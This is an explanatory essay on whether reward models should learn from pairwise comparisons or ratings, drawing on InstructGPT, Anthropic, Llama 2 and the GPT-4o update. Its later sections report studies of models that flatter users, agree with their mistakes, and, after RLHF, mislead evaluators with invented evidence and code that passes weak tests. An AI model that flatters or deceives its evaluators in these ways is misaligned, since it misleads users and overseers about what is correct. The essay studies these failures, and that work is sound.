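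A reward model can be more accurate when it receives both responses together. *ReinDriveGen* (2026) trained two reward models on pairs of generated vehicle images, using the same frozen image network. The model that judged both images together chose correctly 95% of the time on test data, against 91% for the one that scored them separately. The models differed only in how they received the data and combined the two images.

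Wang and colleagues found the opposite for text. They trained a model to read two responses, write a justification like those the annotators had given, and name the winner. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, below every model in their main comparison. Without the written justification, the score rose to 90.0. They suspect that the task is harder because the model implicitly has to score both responses before it can choose. They caution that they had only about 6,600 examples, with justifications in no fixed form, so the result may not apply to later models that learn to reason by reinforcement learning.

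Joint judgements are awkward to use in training a policy. *Think Before You Score* (2026), which is about generated images, reports that pairwise judges often change their verdict when the two candidates swap places, especially if the judge is a small model. Comparing every pair also takes a lot of computation. If a method such as GRPO samples 16 responses per prompt, rating them separately takes 16 scores, but comparing every pair takes 120 comparisons, or 240 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. *RewardAnything* (2025) points out that this becomes impractical when the judge writes long reasoning for every comparison.

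*Think Before You Score* therefore uses human pairwise preferences to train a model that scores each candidate separately. *PaTaRM* takes a similar approach with text, on the grounds that consistent ratings are often noisier and more expensive to collect than comparisons. Both train on comparisons but compute rewards without them. Neither tests whether ratings from the same annotators would have worked as well.

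### What a decisive experiment would hold fixed

A decisive experiment would randomly assign people from one pool to rate single responses, rate two side by side, or compare two side by side. The first two groups would differ only in whether they see a second response, and the last two only in whether they rate or compare. Random assignment would also avoid the problem in HelpSteer2-Preference, where each annotator's ratings could influence the preferences that followed.

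All three groups would judge the same responses to the same prompts. Some responses should contain known errors, so the researchers can measure accuracy as well as agreement.

Each group of annotators would work the same number of paid hours, including reading time. A faster method would then produce more judgements, and a question that takes longer, such as how much an improvement is worth, would be useful only if its answers made up for the smaller number of judgements.

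Every model would start from the same weights and have the same computing budget and number of tuning attempts. The researchers would train on the ratings in three ways: with ordinary regression, with difference regression, and with a logistic loss after converting each pair of ratings to a winner. Comparing the first two runs would isolate the effect of pairing in the loss. Comparing the third with a logistic model trained on direct comparisons would isolate the effect of asking people for comparisons instead of ratings.

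The experiment should mainly compare the quality of the trained policies, since a benchmark made of pairs may favour models trained on pairs. Human judges may also favour policies trained on the same format of feedback that the judges use, a difficulty that problems with checkable answers avoid. Open-ended answers require a large experiment. If one policy truly wins 52% of direct contests against another, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 4,900 contests, almost ten times the number of prompts in ArenaHard. Each kind of feedback also needs several training runs, because two policies trained on the same data can differ by chance.

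## What deployed systems show

Laboratories that build chatbots have rarely set out to test comparisons against ratings, but their papers describe what data they collected and sometimes explain why. Researchers have also examined which kinds of responses people preferred in these data.

### What laboratories collected, and why

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how annotators for InstructGPT rated each response from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. They then ranked the four to nine responses to each prompt and could mark ties. The researchers split the rankings into pairs, dropped the ties, and trained the reward model only on the remaining pairs.

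The InstructGPT researchers said they had annotators rank several responses at once to collect comparisons faster. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking without ties carries at most 18.5 bits, about half the 36 bits that independent judgements could carry. A ranking also can't contain a cycle, so it hides any circular preferences an annotator has. When the researchers shuffled the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they had to process all the pairs from a prompt together. Speed is a reason to rank responses instead of comparing them two at a time, but not a reason to prefer rankings to ratings, which the same annotators had already given.

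*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers at Anthropic chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn. The crowdworkers marked their preference on a graded scale, and the conversation continued from the reply they chose. The researchers discarded preferences of the weakest grade and treated all the others as equal wins. They argue that human feedback is most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise. This argument supports asking people for feedback but doesn't explain why the feedback should be comparisons. Comparisons did suit the chat format, because each conversation needed one reply to continue from.

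Crowdworkers who were trying to provoke harmful behaviour had to choose the more harmful reply, so their conversations became increasingly harmful. Bai and colleagues think this method covered bad behaviour thoroughly but was probably a poor way to teach good behaviour.

Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two responses, and said whether their choice was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. *Llama 2* (2023) gives the most explicit reason for the format, saying that two-way comparisons let Meta collect the most diverse prompts. This is a good argument for pairs over long rankings, but it favours rating one response per prompt even more, unless writing the prompts takes most of the time. An annotator who reads 36 responses covers 4 prompts with rankings of nine, 18 with pairs, and 36 with single ratings.

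Meta used labels of how strongly annotators preferred a response to set a margin in the loss, and found that this helped its helpfulness reward model, especially on clearly different responses. On Meta's own helpfulness data, that model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs and 54.7% of the "negligibly better" ones. A margin made no difference in later tests on HelpSteer2-Preference. Meta also left out every pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, so the data didn't include all of the annotators' preferences.

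Lambert, in *Preference Data*, gives the more general reason that it is much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, and Liu and colleagues make the same point. This explains why developers went beyond having models imitate human-written answers, but not why they would choose comparisons over ratings, since rating answers doesn't require writing them either.

### Current practice

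Laboratories now disclose less about their preference data. Lambert reports that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. As of 2026, no developer of an open model has released all its human preference data together with its collection methods. The largest recent public datasets of human preferences are in the HelpSteer series.

According to Lambert, developers still commonly train on human comparisons and keep any ratings as extra information. They need fresh comparisons of their own model's responses, which makes the data expensive. A small contract might cost about $500,000 and deliver weekly batches for six weeks. Many new teams avoid this expense by using AI judgements or existing reward models. Developers also pay people to write prompts and to work on tasks at the limit of what models can do.

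Developers can train a model with a pairwise loss even when nobody has compared the responses. In mathematics, a program can check the answers and pair a correct one with an incorrect one. For an instruction such as "start each sentence with the letter g", a developer can generate one poem with the instruction and one without it, then label the first as the winner.

A deployed model may also learn from many signals at once. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several things its rewards are meant to measure, including whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. OpenAI doesn't say there how it collects or weights each signal. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gives more detail about an older model, Anthropic's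 Claude 2, whose reward model learned helpfulness from human judgements and harmlessness from AI judgements.

### Flattery

Sycophancy, in this research, means seeking a person's approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with a mistake. To find out whether human comparisons encourage it, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. For each of 23 features, such as truthfulness or agreement with the user's beliefs, GPT-4 said which response had more of it. The researchers then predicted the human choices with

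$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\,\phi_i\Big)$$

where $\phi_i$ is 1 if A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much the feature matters. This is a Bradley-Terry model in which the score gap is a weighted sum of differences between the responses. It predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

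Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which response won, though truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 points, from 50% to 56%. Training can make a small preference much larger. A 56% win rate corresponds to a score gap of 0.24. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the favoured response by $e^{2.4}$, or about 11. A model that flattered half the time would then flatter 92% of the time, if the responses were otherwise equal. But training would also amplify the preference for truth, so the result depends on which preference is stronger for a given prompt.

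During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise arguments that the user liked and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Some sycophancy was already present when this stage began, so the reward model can't have caused all of it. But using the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses from another model reduced sycophancy on two of three measures.

Sharma and colleagues also wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions. Claude 2's reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Part of the difference could be due to explanation, since the bare correction gave none. A correction with an explanation usually scored above the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Crowdworkers who couldn't look anything up also usually preferred the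 explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to judge how far each response agreed with the user's claim. The grader also judged whether the claim was valid, because agreement isn't a fault when the user is right. The study covered Anthropic's data, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. The last column of the table leaves out pairs in which both responses agreed with the user equally.

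| Dataset | Winner more agreeable | Equal | Winner less agreeable | More agreeable response wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 58.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 58.9% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52.5% |

Some of this preference is harmless. When users made valid factual claims, the winning response was the more agreeable one 14 to 15 percentage points more often than it was the less agreeable one in the first two datasets. The preference is worrying when the user is wrong. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

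All three datasets consist of comparisons, so the comparison format can't by itself explain why they reward agreement so differently. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the differences come from who judged the responses and what they were asked to do. Chatbot Arena's voters choose between answers to their own questions, Anthropic's crowdworkers played the part of a user, and Community Alignment was designed to study people with diverse values. These explanations are tentative because the datasets also contain different prompts and responses.

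Flattery can also arise without human comparisons. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on scores from an AI judge that followed written criteria. When the criteria emphasised values such as supportiveness and social harmony, the model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when the criteria played those values down. The researchers picked 20 values that seemed likely to have this effect; values picked at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. In a separate test of 14 models, placing a description of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points without further training.

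### Length and formatting

Lambert lists wordiness and formatting habits among the biases that pass from preference data into models, and considers them easier to detect and reduce than sycophancy. One way to detect them is to add them to the Bradley-Terry model, as the operators of Chatbot Arena did in 2024. In a version with length alone, the log-odds that chatbot A beats chatbot B are

$$s_A-s_B+\gamma\,(\text{length}_A-\text{length}_B)$$

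where the lengths are those of the two answers in that vote. If $\gamma$ is positive, longer answers win more often than the chatbots' scores explain. The operators also included headings, lists and bold text, and found that length had the largest effect.

The length correction treats extra length as having no value. If a longer answer wins because it contains a step that the shorter one leaves out, the correction removes some of the credit for that step. This matters more in a reward model, whose scores influence how long a trained model's answers are, than on a leaderboard, which readers can view with or without the correction.

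Longer answers can also be favored when people vote on answers one at a time. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Singhal and colleagues in which a model trained on upvotes from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, wrote longer answers of lower quality. But readers of that site see several answers on one page, so an upvote may involve some comparison.

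### Convincing wrong answers

A reward model can predict people's choices accurately and still give high scores to false answers. When Bai and colleagues trained one on helpfulness comparisons alone, the differences between its scores predicted win rates in held-out data very closely, as the logistic formula requires. Yet their crowdworkers often preferred responses with web addresses that didn't work. In a separate test, a reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons made three confident mistakes, each time scoring a thorough but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance. Anthropic's researchers wrote the worst of these examples, so it may not resemble a language model's output.

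Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes this problem worse. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Evaluators could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to test it. The researchers knew the correct verdicts, so they could measure how often people accepted wrong output.

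One reward for the reading task was a reward model trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, and the other was trained on 8,525 judgements of single arguments. The reward for the programming task was an automatic check of whether a program passed two simple tests, chosen to imitate how people check code.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong output accepted before | Wrong output accepted after |
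|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, comparisons | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, single judgements | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely increased how often the models' answers were correct, but people approved of them more. In the reading task, people accepted wrong answers 23.5 percentage points more often after the models were trained on comparisons, and 24.1 points more often after they were trained on judgements of single arguments. The two reward models also differed in their prompts, annotators and amount of data, so these results don't isolate the effect of the judgement format. Still, judging one argument at a time didn't prevent people from accepting more wrong answers.

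The evaluators explained how they had been misled. The trained reading model's invented evidence was more believable, and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. The trained programming model's code was harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests while failing others. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their output misled people far less. The problem therefore arose mainly because the reward did not match correctness.

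Evaluators saw only one argument or program at a time. Seeing an argument for the other answer might have exposed the invented evidence, which would be an advantage of comparisons, but Wen and colleagues didn't test this.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

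In its fuller account in May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A click is a judgement of a single response, so it is closer to a rating than to a comparison. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI doesn't say whether that signal came from comparisons.

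Flattery grew when single-response feedback gained influence, which could be read as evidence for comparisons. But the comparison data from Chatbot Arena also reward agreement with mistaken users, and comparing two responses doesn't cancel the effect of flattery when one flatters more than the other. OpenAI had also tried the update on a small number of users before its release. Its trials of this kind measure side-by-side preferences and clicks, among other things, and the results looked good overall. OpenAI doesn't report these measures separately, so the side-by-side preferences may have been less favourable than the rest. Some of its expert testers, who judged the model's behaviour and not just whether they liked its answers, had said that it felt slightly off.

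The fault is therefore more likely in what users approve of as they read an answer. Both formats can record that approval, so a different judge might help more than a different format. Lambert mentions a question inspired by John Schulman, an InstructGPT researcher, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the responses. A separate judge has less reason to enjoy the flattery, but only the person who wrote the prompt knows exactly what they wanted. For InstructGPT, most of the prompts came from customers, and hired annotators judged the responses. At Anthropic and Meta, annotators judged responses to their own prompts.

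### Why these observations cannot settle the choice

Successes, like failures, are hard to attribute to pairwise comparisons. Annotators preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it was built from, 85% of the time, but InstructGPT had also learned from about 13,000 prompts with human-written answers. Bai and colleagues note that Google's LaMDA, a chatbot from the same year, used absolute ratings. LaMDA also used supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning and started from a different model, so we can learn little about either kind of feedback by comparing it with InstructGPT.

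The reported failures are also a biased sample. Suppose developers train 95 chatbots on comparisons and 5 on ratings, and a fifth of each group flatter their users. Then 19 of the 20 flattering chatbots were trained on comparisons, even though the format made no difference. Public data have the same imbalance, so researchers looking for flattery mostly have comparisons to examine.

Some drawbacks would never appear in a report of this kind. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days because they could compare the model with the version they had used the week before. If a chatbot is slightly worse than it would have been with another kind of feedback, nobody has the other version to compare it with.
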